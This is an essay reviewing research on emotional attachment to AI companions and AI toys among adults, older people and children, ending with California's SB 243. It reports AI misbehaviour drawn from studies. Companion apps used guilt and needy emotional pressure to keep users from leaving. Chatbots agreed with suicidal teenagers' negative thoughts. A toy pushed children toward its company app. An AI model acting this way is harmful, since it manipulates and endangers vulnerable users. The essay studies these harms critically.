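Psychologists look for four signs that a relationship is an attachment: the person tries to stay close to the other, becomes distressed when they are apart, turns to them as a safe haven, and uses them as a secure base. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Replika users seem to seek closeness. Fourteen of them told interviewers that they talked to the app every day, for anything from minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others chatted before bed. How close users feel is better evidence than how often they log on, since many people check their email just as regularly. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone else they rated except a close family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human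 relationships.

Replika users also predicted that they would mourn losing their companion more than losing a favorite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. They expected to mourn only a pet more. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by the other losses, so they seem to have had grief in mind rather than inconvenience.

The evidence that companions are a safe haven includes the experiments in which a conversation eased loneliness until about the next day. In addition, in a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 wrote, without being asked, that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can know what would have happened to them otherwise, but it would be wrong to ignore their reports. But audits have found that companion apps often respond badly to users who mention depression or self-harm, which makes them unreliable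 as a safe haven when users most need one.

De Freitas himself calls the evidence for a secure base the most tentative. He cites a six-week trial he coauthored of a companion designed to improve college students' wellbeing. Students who got it became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who got nothing. But students can feel connected to a university without exploring it, and some of the benefit may have come from having any new activity. A more direct test would ask people to do something slightly daunting, such as joining a club where they know nobody, and check whether those with a companion are more likely to do it.

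All four signs describe the user's behavior and feelings, so a companion can produce them without feeling anything, as Harlow's cloth figures did. The signs show that the companion matters to the user, but not how well it looks after the user.

### Companions that seem to need their users

A company can make an AI companion talk as if it had needs, and De Freitas argues that this draws on users' urge to look after others. When users try to log off, they have to give up a source of comfort and leave a companion that seems to need them.

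His main evidence is an audit of how companions respond to goodbyes. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Of the companions' 1,200 replies, 37% used emotional pressure to keep the user there. Some tried to make the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), some hinted at a secret or a selfie the user would miss, and one described grabbing the user's wrist. Five of the six apps did this. The exception, as the researchers had predicted, was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

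The researchers found farewells in only 12% to 23% of real conversations in three other datasets. If those rates held on the audited apps, users would meet this pressure in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. But people said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones, so the pressure would fall mostly on the most engaged users.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. But the replies also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the messages were needy or coercive.

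However, these experiments don't support the idea that companions exploit the urge to give care. People stayed out of curiosity or anger at the message, and the researchers did not report concern for the chatbot as a reason. That may be because participants had only just started using it. De Freitas predicts that guilt appeals will work better on people who are already attached, which is plausible but untested.

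Li of the UBC team suggested that people need to give support as well as receive it. If so, wanting to look after a companion may not be all bad. A companion that asked a lonely man for advice about its imaginary garden might make him feel useful. But it would deceive him unless he understood that there was no garden, and a company that profits from his attention would have a reason to make the companion ask for more and more help.

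### Trials lasting three or four weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika every day for 21 days or to play word games. Overall, the companion made no difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

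Within the Replika group, people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people. Seeing a companion as humanlike may help people benefit from it. But the researchers did not assign this belief at random, and people who are enthusiastic about a chatbot may also overstate its effects.

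Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, that followed 981 people using a chatbot for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. There was no group without AI. Neither the text or voice format nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

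People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all of these outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not decide how long each person chatted, so this result doesn't establish that heavy use is harmful. Someone having a lonely month may well talk to a chatbot more because of it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open language model to produce five versions that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship with the user. The warmest joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user, and the coldest was formal and distant. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered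 questions again a month later.

The warmer versions made people more attached. On 0-to-100 scales, people who talked to them felt 10 points more understood than people who talked to the colder versions, and 6 points sadder when the conversations ended. The researchers assigned the versions at random, and none of them is supposed to feel anything, so the AI's manner must have caused the difference. Six points is a small difference, but these people had spent less than four hours in total with the AI.

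The warm versions' advantage in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth conversation. Over the month, people also felt less understood, yet sadder about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which a person keeps wanting something they enjoy less and less. But most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, so a milder reading is that people were a bit sad about saying goodbye.

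Four weeks of daily conversation did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health. The comparison group talked to the AI only once that month, so it is close to a group without AI. Together with the word-game trial, this suggests that the average adult is about as lonely after a few weeks with a companion as before.

### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

A trial of a few weeks could miss harm that builds up slowly. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the study of students and the chatbot Sam, followed adults from four English-speaking countries for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys and 979 answered all four. In each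 survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used a chatbot for conversation, companionship or advice about their lives.

Folk and Dunn's results depend on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, isolation and chatbot use seemed to influence each other. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated at the next survey. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict feeling less connected.

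Both measures therefore suggest that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but only one suggests that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Many people in the panel didn't use chatbots socially, but nobody assigned them to abstain, so they are not a control group. If a man's friends are moving away one by one, their leaving could cause him both to talk to a chatbot more in March and to feel lonelier in July.

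Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, propose that companions could do harm by taking up time people would have spent with each other. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

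The effect is very small. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and through this route their wellbeing was about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The study also can't show that chatbots replaced time with other people. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so users who saw few people then may have seen few people all along. Three of the six wellbeing questions were about loneliness, belonging and support from others, so some link with in-person company was almost guaranteed.

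Only 37% of the original users took part in the second survey, mostly because the rest had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the other 331, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217 over the year.

Studies that compare using a companion with using no AI have so far found little lasting effect, good or bad, apart from the benefit in the six-week student trial. The worrying results come from comparing heavier users with lighter ones, which makes it hard to separate the companion's effects from people's reasons for using it.

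### Close to an AI without believing it feels

Averages may also hide very different kinds of relationship. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI for social purposes, three-quarters of them with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. They sorted the users into five groups by how close they felt to the AI, what they used it for and whether they thought it could have experiences such as joy or fear. All scores below run from 1 to 7, and "connection" measures how much talking to the AI made people feel close and cared for.

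| Group | Share of users | Belief that the AI feels | Connection | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate and bonded | 6.5% | 3.9 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Intimate but casual | 35.9% | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Neutral | 22.2% | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Disengaged | 27.2% | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| AI as an object | 8.3% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Even the most devoted users, on average, did not quite agree that their AI could feel anything, yet they felt strongly connected to it. In the terms used earlier, they had the impression of being cared for without the considered belief. Belief was still relevant, since the two groups that most firmly rejected the idea that AI has feelings also felt the least connection.

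The devoted users were also the least lonely, which suggests that closeness to an AI doesn't always isolate people. But the groups explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, compared with 34% for connection. People answered the survey only once, so we can't tell whether the AI made them less lonely or whether sociable people also get on well with chatbots.

Users may carry much of their relationship with one AI companion over to a new chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot called Study Bot. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their impressions of the two began to converge. Because this took only three short conversations, it suggests that people expect from a new chatbot what they have learned to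 expect from an old one, much as Bowlby thought people carry expectations from one relationship to the next. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show how someone new to companions would have reacted.

### Older, bereaved and isolated adults

Most of the studies above provide little evidence about people who are old or have few others to talk to. Folk and Dunn's participants were 40 years old on average, and nobody who answered the second Character.AI survey was over 66.

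According to *Human-AI attachment* (2026), a 2008 study found that nursing-home residents became attached to both a living dog and Aibo, a robot dog. They gave the robot a lower social status, but the study found no significant difference in how attached they were overall or in how much each dog substituted for human company. This is one of the few comparisons between a companion that may be fond of a person and one that can't be. It suggests that older people's attachment doesn't depend on whether the companion can be fond of them. However, being attached to a companion doesn't necessarily mean benefiting from it, and a small study could miss a moderate difference.

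De Freitas worries that older people may be especially open to companions that act needy, because many have lost the relatives or pets they once cared for. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports his view that developers would have to prompt chatbots for the elderly carefully, and that regulators might need to step in. A robot dog that prompts its owner to pat it raises a milder version of the same issue, because she can set it aside without being accused of neglect.

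Studies of breakups offer some indirect evidence about people whose partner has died. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomized trial that compared adults who had one session with a chatbot, which helped them rethink their beliefs about the breakup, with adults who only filled in questionnaires. The session reduced distress, and the benefit lasted. But one structured session is more like a therapy exercise than a companion, and a widow can't see her husband's death as a lucky escape, as someone might see a breakup. In Folk and Dunn's panel, people felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, so losing a partner doesn't automatically lead people to use an AI.

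Socially anxious people may find a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, which could give them practice or a way to avoid people altogether. Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven students for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, and some described avoidance. Students who called themselves secure used ChatGPT to sort out their thoughts before talking to their partners, while those who called themselves avoidant used it when they were most upset. One avoidant student admitted that it might be a "crutch" that spared them from being vulnerable with another person. However, avoidant people are not necessarily socially anxious, and all seven students had a partner they could turn to instead of the chatbot.

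Someone kept at home by illness or disability may have no other company in the evening. Compared with being alone, talking to an AI companion eases loneliness fairly well for an hour but makes little difference over a month. An hour's relief each day is worth having if the person would otherwise spend that hour miserable, even if their score on a loneliness questionnaire never changes.

The most isolated users also seem to do worst. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions have lower wellbeing. That might be because companions don't give them the support they need, or because isolated, unhappy people are the most likely to ask a chatbot for support.

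Other people also help decide whether the alternative to an AI companion is a person or nobody. A care home can buy companions for residents who get no visitors, but it can also use them as a reason to stop paying the volunteer coordinator who used to find visitors. A good trial would therefore assign older people who live alone to get a companion, a weekly call from a volunteer, or neither until the trial was over. After six months, the researchers should count how many people each participant had spoken to and ask how lonely they felt.

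### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies can suddenly change or withdraw a companion. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and users complained that their companions had become "cold," "hollow" or "lobotomized." Later that year the Soulmate app shut down, and some users held digital funerals.

De Freitas describes a study that compared Reddit posts about the Replika change with posts about OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but the Replika posts contained more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. People who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for its return. We can't estimate from the posts how common such grief is, because people who were barely affected had little reason to write.

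In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) looked more closely at how people make sense of these losses. They used a language model to find posts about endings in five Reddit communities, then read about 800 themselves. Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company's software. One said a companion was "trapped behind the Safety Layer," and another was pleased to have partly "reincarnated" one on a rival service.

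Users who thought they could get their companion back often kept trying, by reloading old conversations, moving them to other apps and looking for ways around new restrictions. One called this a "cyclical sequence of pain." Those who believed the companion was gone for good were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. This resembles what Robertson saw in separated children, who protested before they despaired. A child's protest often brings the parent back, but nothing a user does can make a company restore an old model. It looks possible because the app and the chat history are still there.

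Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to cope better. That may be because they were in control, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest, or because people leave when they are ready to. But one married father, who deleted his companion because he thought about it constantly, wrote that he felt empty afterwards. Another user said a companion had given them the confidence to come out as transgender, and then left it to live more fully offline. This is the closest thing to a secure base in these studies, although it is one person's story.

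### Proposals for safer endings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companies design the end of a companion as carefully as the beginning. Endings should be explicit, so that users don't spend months trying to reverse them. The app should give users room to grieve and direct them toward what comes next, present role-play as practice for real conversations, and encourage users to rely on other people. In their mock-ups, the companion is a small cloud, because people know that clouds don't last. When a user has made progress, such as contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the cloud suggests that it may be time to part and reviews what the user has learned.

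Nobody has tested these designs on people who were losing a companion, and they fit some users much better than others. A shy student might be glad to move on from his companion, but a housebound woman of 80 who has told hers about her day for two years may have nobody else to turn to, and she could reasonably feel rejected.

De Freitas would rather keep the features that make an attachment secure, such as constant availability, validation and empathetic replies, and remove sudden updates, inconsistent responses to crises and guilt appeals. His approach suits the housebound woman better, but it depends on the company staying in business. The two proposals are compatible if users can keep a stable companion for as long as the service lasts, leave whenever they like without the companion pressuring them to stay, and get clear, early warning if the company is going to end the service.

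Companies could also make companions a little less captivating. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderately warm versions were the most appealing and the ones people grew most attached to, while the very warmest put people off. People also liked a warm AI more at first than they did a month later, so a company that tunes its companion to please new users may produce one that long-term users enjoy less but still find hard to leave. Zhang and colleagues suggest judging companions by what happens to users' wider social lives instead of by time spent in the app. They also suggest building some companions that join conversations between friends or relatives, though an isolated user may have no one to invite.

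## Children and teenagers who use AI companions

Most participants in the studies of long-term use were adults who had chosen an app and could delete it. A three-year-old doesn't choose her talking toy, and she has known few people to compare it with. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak) reports that a University of Cambridge team looked for research on how AI toys affect early development and found only seven studies. All seven came out between 2019 and 2022, before large language models became common, and only one of the toys, a reading robot called Luka, is on sale. Spichak also cites an estimate that companies sold 22 million AI toys in 2025.

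### Young children with a talking soft toy

The Cambridge team therefore ran its own study and kept it small to watch each child closely. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how the researchers filmed 14 children aged three to five at London children's centers. The children played with Gabbo, a soft toy with a built-in chatbot, made by Curio. The researchers then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to encourage conversation.

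Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it. When a five-year-old told it "I love you," it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When a three-year-old said he was sad, Gabbo told him not to worry because it was "a happy little bot." The design magazine Dezeen reports that the toy had misheard this as "you're sad." Gabbo also talked over children who tried to interrupt and mistook parents' voices for the child's. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

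By Ainsworth's standard, Gabbo failed both children. It misinterpreted the sad boy's signal and replied cheerfully. It seems to have recognized the girl's declaration of love, but a safety rule produced an answer that a five-year-old couldn't be expected to understand. Better speech recognition would help with the first problem, and the company could immediately change the rule about what the toy may discuss, which caused the second.

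Jenny Gibson, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Dezeen that the toy shouldn't say it loves a child back. She suggests it could call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and add, "but you can give me a hug." She would want to test this with families first. Her reply is honest about the toy's lack of such feelings and still responds to the child's affection, so comparing it with "I love you too" would show whether small children find honesty less comforting.

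### Older children who turned on their toys

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with the Curio toys Gabbo, Grem and Grok in two sessions at the University of Washington. The children belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology. They played in twos and threes, then finished comic strips about what might happen next with an AI toy.

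At first the children treated the toys as new acquaintances and asked about their names, birthdays and favorite foods. When one toy said its favorite number was seven, the children squealed and a girl called Ivy (all names are pseudonyms) hugged it. She was disappointed that the toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

The conversations kept breaking down. A toy would switch off if a child said "go to sleep" but not if he said "go to bed." When a child asked for a story, it would ask what he wanted to do today. When a child asked for music, it would send him to the company's phone app, and two boys called this advertising. The children repeated themselves, spoke louder, shook the toys and banged them on the head. One boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times."

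Some of the children then became hostile. They called the toys "ugly" and "dumb" and joked about throwing them in the ocean, and one boy kept saying he wanted to kill his. The toys stayed friendly and often apologized. Dangol and colleagues worry that such toys teach children that any treatment of others is acceptable, and they ask whether toys should set limits or signal discomfort. A toy could decline to continue a cruel game without acting hurt. Acting hurt would mislead the child about the toy's feelings, much as companions that act needy mislead adults who try to log off. It is unclear how much the insults matter, since children have always been rough with dolls and the study didn't check how these children treated their friends afterwards.

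Children may want kinder companions when they design their own. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) gave 76 children aged seven to nine software for designing a talking version of a toy they already had. Over two weeks of lessons, most of them designed toys with friendly personalities and supportive roles. When a toy's replies didn't match what they had in mind, children usually corrected it, kept trying or tested it again, and few went back to change the settings. However, a teacher led the lessons, which may have discouraged children from designing unfriendly toys.

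### Toys that fail at responding

These studies provide little evidence on whether responsiveness is enough without feeling, because the toys were often unresponsive. In the earlier table, a toy that mishears sadness and talks over a child would be closer to neglectful institutions (little feeling and little response) than to AI companions. One boy in Washington and his partner said that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, "interrupts less" and "responds faster," and the boy thought an Alexa inside a stuffed animal would be fine. He complained about how the toy responded but didn't seem to mind that it had no feelings.

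Better models will probably remove many of these failures. A toy that hears well, waits its turn and plays along with an imaginary present would be a much better test of what felt care adds. It would also be easier to love, and some of the children in these studies who gave up on a toy within the hour might have kept talking to a better one for months. However, a better model won't stop a company from steering children to its app or designing a toy that is hard to switch off.

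Both studies were also short, and an adult was always nearby. The Washington sessions each included about 45 minutes of play and drawing. Children test a new toy, and the researchers did not film how the same children talked to it when they were alone with it weeks later.

### What children think the toy feels

Unlike a baby, a preschooler may have a view about whether her toy cares for her. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the American Psychological Association, cites research in which children believed that their robot playmates had feelings and deserved fair treatment. In one study, five-year-olds cared about their reputation with a robot. So perceived care could already matter to children at an age when they are easily misled about it.

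The psychologist Pilyoung Kim told Children and Screens, an institute that studies digital media and child development, that young children tend to place chatbots somewhere between machines and people. In one of her studies, a little over 20 children talked with a chatbot and with a parent while researchers recorded activity in the front of the brain. Overall activity was similar, but in children who thought the chatbot was more humanlike, a region that helps people work out what others think and feel was more active with the chatbot. This fits the idea that these children were treating the chatbot as having a mind. However, the sample was tiny, and the result doesn't show that they thought the chatbot cared about them.

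Kim also noticed that the chatbot praised nearly every idea a child had, and that the children's faces lit up. Parents doing the same storytelling activity encouraged the children but didn't praise every turn. A child's delight in a chatbot may therefore come more from constant compliments than from any belief about its feelings.

### An AI that claims to care and one that denies it

The best evidence on perceived care in young people comes from an online experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), *I am here for you*. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. Both chatbots were kind and encouraged her to speak to the group again. One also told her "I care" and promised that it had her back, while the other mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings. The children rated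 both chatbots from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Chatbot that claims to care | Chatbot that denies having feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Humanlike | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Trustworthy | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Emotionally close | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Helpful | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Kim told Children and Screens that about two-thirds of the children preferred the chatbot that claimed to care. Some of those who chose the chatbot that denied having feelings found the first one "too creepy" or thought it was trying too hard. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the chatbot that denied having feelings. Kim and colleagues say the children found the two similarly helpful, although the chatbots' average ratings differed slightly more for helpfulness than for trust.

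Most of these children seem to like hearing that a chatbot cares, or at least reading it in someone else's conversation. But the two chatbots differed in more than that claim. One used the first person and called the student brave, while the other talked about what research shows and what many students feel. A 13-year-old could easily prefer the first because the second sounded impersonal. To test the effect of that claim alone, researchers would need a third chatbot that was as warm and personal as the first but admitted that it had no feelings, much as Gibson suggests for toys.

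Children who preferred the caring chatbot tended to have worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other chatbot or liked both. Kim and colleagues think these children are at greater risk of relying on AI for emotional support. They may also be the children who most need a kind word. The experiment measured what children preferred, not what happened to them, so it can't settle whether the risk or the need matters more.

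### How many teenagers confide in AI

The most quoted figure on teenagers, that 72% have used an AI companion, comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted for Common Sense Media in spring 2025. The figure includes anyone who had tried one once, while 52% of respondents used one at least a few times a month. The survey also counted ChatGPT if teenagers used it as a companion, and Robb later told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary chatbot use.

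Of the 758 teenagers who had used a companion, 33% had discussed something important or serious with it instead of with a person. That is about 24% of all the teenagers in the survey, and half of those had done it only once or twice. Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less. Two-thirds of teenagers found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends, but the survey also asked this of teenagers who had never used a companion.

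Newer surveys ask more directly about emotional support. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* covers 1,458 teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025, and Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged nine and older surveyed in March 2026.

| Survey | Ages | What they had used AI for | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Emotional or mental health support from an AI companion | 12% |
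| Pew Research Center | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with any AI | about 32% |

The last figure is higher at least partly because the question is broader. A girl who once asked a chatbot how to apologize to a friend has discussed a personal problem but might not call it emotional support. The surveys therefore don't show that the practice nearly tripled in six months. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another survey that found 18% of American teenagers using AI for "personal and relational support," which falls in between.

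A quarter of the children who had discussed feelings or problems with AI said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. They make up only about 8% of everyone surveyed, but their answer is striking. They reported perceiving care from something they presumably knew was a machine.

### Loneliness and cases of serious harm

In the 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI every day said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Lonelier children were also more likely to talk to AI about their feelings. Common Sense Media notes that lonely children may be turning to AI for support, or heavy use may be displacing healthier ways of coping. Age could explain part of the pattern, since older teenagers use AI more and may also be lonelier. The survey counted all AI use, including homework.

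Only studies that follow the same children over time could begin to separate these explanations. Folk and Dunn followed adults this way, and their results still depended on how they measured loneliness. Researchers do not seem to have published a comparable study of children or teenagers who use companions.

The most serious evidence of harm comes from individual cases. Robb and Mann describe the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become emotionally attached to an AI companion, and the case of a 17-year-old who became isolated and had violent meltdowns after talking to one. Scientific American reports that several AI companies, including OpenAI, face legal action over teenagers' use of their chatbots. According to Kim and colleagues, transcripts from highly publicized suicides contain intimate, affirming language, and chatbots sometimes agreed with a user's negative thoughts.

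A transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a child in danger a terrible answer, but not how often this happens or whether the child would have lived without the chatbot. The chatbot in such cases is unresponsive as well as unfeeling, since agreeing with a desperate boy's worst thoughts doesn't respond to what he needs. Still, someone who loved him would probably have done more than choose better words. A frightened friend might have called his parents. Robb and Mann want companies to connect users who mention suicide or self-harm to professional help immediately, which would imitate the way a caring person gets help.

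Parents may not hear about less extreme problems. In the 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen one produce something they thought wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of those who had seen this told a trusted adult.

### When a children's robot stops working

Prinstein warned senators about a toy that acts as a toddler's friend only for as long as her parents pay for a subscription. Something similar had already happened in December 2024, when the American company Embodied announced that it was closing. Embodied made Moxie, an $800 robot that relied on the company's servers to talk with children about feelings and friendship. The company gave parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children, and some parents posted videos of their children crying. It later offered software that let technically minded owners keep their robots running.

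The videos show that some children were upset, which we would expect if they were attached to the robot, but also if they had lost a favorite toy. Parents had little reason to film a child who wasn't upset. Nobody seems to have followed the children to see how long their sadness lasted, or whether those with few friends took it harder.

The Washington children imagined a milder kind of withdrawal in one of the comic strips, where an AI toy forgets a child's friends and then asks for money to extend its memory. A girl called Sofia accepted the toy's excuse but haggled over the price, asking whether she would "really need to pay $4.99 a month." Dangol and colleagues point out that she treated the toy as if it could decide what to charge. A child who thinks this way could mistake a company's business decision for a choice by her AI friend.

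Other children were less forgiving. In a strip where the toy reveals a secret, one boy drew himself throwing the toy in the trash, while Ivy thought it should apologize and planned not to tell it any more secrets. The children had just met the toy, so their drawings are weak evidence of how a child would react after a year. *Disrupted Companionship*, a 2026 study of what happens when AI companions are interrupted, suggests that the effects probably vary with the nature of the disruption and the design around it. For a four-year-old, that design would have to give her parents enough warning to prepare her.

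### The developmental scientists' warning

*Scientists issue urgent warning about AI and young children* (Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, September 2025) sets out concerns about children under about three. The 19 signatories include Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff, who worked on the experiment in which toddlers learned verbs over video calls, and Dana Suskind, a surgeon who gives deaf children cochlear implants. A longer commentary, *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact* (Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2025), explains the reasoning.

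They argue that babies bond through touch, smell, eye contact and voice together, and that an AI has no skin and no oxytocin. A good imitation might still fool a baby, and nobody knows how the baby's brain would develop through exchanges that are "contingent, but emotionally hollow." They also argue that babies need the slightly irregular timing of real people and need to deal with other people's difficult emotions. A child used to an endlessly patient bot may be less prepared to deal with other children at daycare.

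These concerns are separate, and some would be easier for companies to address than others. Engineers could make a toy's timing less regular or have it disagree now and then. They could give it a warm body, though not one that responds to a baby as a mother's does. They can't give it feelings, if the assumption made here is right. But the commentary contains no evidence that the missing feelings would harm a baby whose toy had a suitable body, good timing and a reasonable amount of friction. Its example of the Romanian orphanages can't show this, because the children there lacked so much else.

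Suskind goes further in her book *Human Raised*. According to Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, she thinks AI is a new kind of social experience whose long-term effects would be unknown even if it imitated parents more closely. She compares it to an infant formula that the chemist Justus von Liebig invented in the 19th century to replace human milk. A French doctor tried it on four newborns, who all died within days.

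The comparison with infant formula is a good reason to test substitutes before giving them to babies, but a weaker reason to think no substitute could ever work. Scientists later learned what formula had to contain, and millions of babies have grown up on it. But a malnourished baby loses weight within weeks, while a child who has missed something in her relationships might not show it until she is at school.

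Roche and colleagues say repeatedly that we do not know what these toys will do, and they expect today's toddlers to be well past the sensitive early years by the time the first results arrive. So the dispute is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. The scientists want limits on the toys until someone shows that they are safe, but companies are selling them while nobody has shown that they are harmful.

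### Practice, language and children with little support

The same scientists accept some uses. Roche and colleagues think AI could help adults detect developmental delays and personalize treatment. In her 2026 conference abstract, *When AI Goes to the Nursery*, Hirsh-Pasek proposes judging products designed to complement learning separately from social companions. Suskind is open to AI tutoring that adds to human teaching. She told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading aloud find it easier with a robot, though they still have to learn to read in front of people.

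Language is the most plausible benefit for small children. Some of the early-years workers in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could eventually help with it, and most parents and educators expected them to help with communication skills. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports both this hope and fears about privacy and safeguarding among people who work with young children. These are expectations, but the story experiment by Ying Xu and colleagues gives them some support. A toy can ask good questions about a story without being a child's friend, and the simple conversational agent in that experiment improved children's understanding about as much as an adult did.

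Some teenagers practice social skills with AI companions. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of users said they had used these skills in real life, most often to start conversations. Girls said so more often than boys (45% versus 34%). The survey didn't test whether these teenagers had become better at talking to people, and 60% of users didn't use companions for practice.

The argument for giving AI companions to children with little support rests more on theory than on evidence. A girl whose parents work nights, or who has no friends at school, may have no one but a chatbot to talk to. A companion that helps her name what is wrong and suggests telling a teacher could do her good even if it feels nothing. Kim herself began this research hoping technology could help children in families under stress. But no trial has compared isolated children who had a companion with similar children who didn't,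 and isolated children also have fewer people to notice when a chatbot gives bad advice.

Prinstein raises the hard case of a child whose parent is hurting her. The child may tell her toy before any adult, because it seems friendly and won't be angry. An unfeeling listener could be the safest one available to her if the company had a reliable way of getting help. Few toymakers seem to have planned for this. An automatic message to the parents could make things much worse, so someone trained in child protection would have to decide what to do.

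Financial pressure could lead to worse uses of AI. Suskind fears that an upbringing by people will become a luxury while poorer families rely on cheap AI. Some practitioners in the Cambridge study feared instead that poorer children would miss out on AI toys. Both could happen, and which is worse depends on whether the toys help. A nursery might buy one to get children talking to each other or because it can't afford another member of staff, and those are quite different uses.

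An executive at the toymaker Miko told NewsNation that its robots encourage children to spend more time with friends and family (*Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*), but the company's slogan is "Artificial Intelligence. Genuine friendship."

### Rules and age limits

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must make clear that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also take steps to prevent sexual content for users they know are minors, and remind those users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025, saying it could lead to a ban on minors using such products. Common Sense Media, which recommends that nobody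 under 18 use AI companions, had campaigned for a ban.

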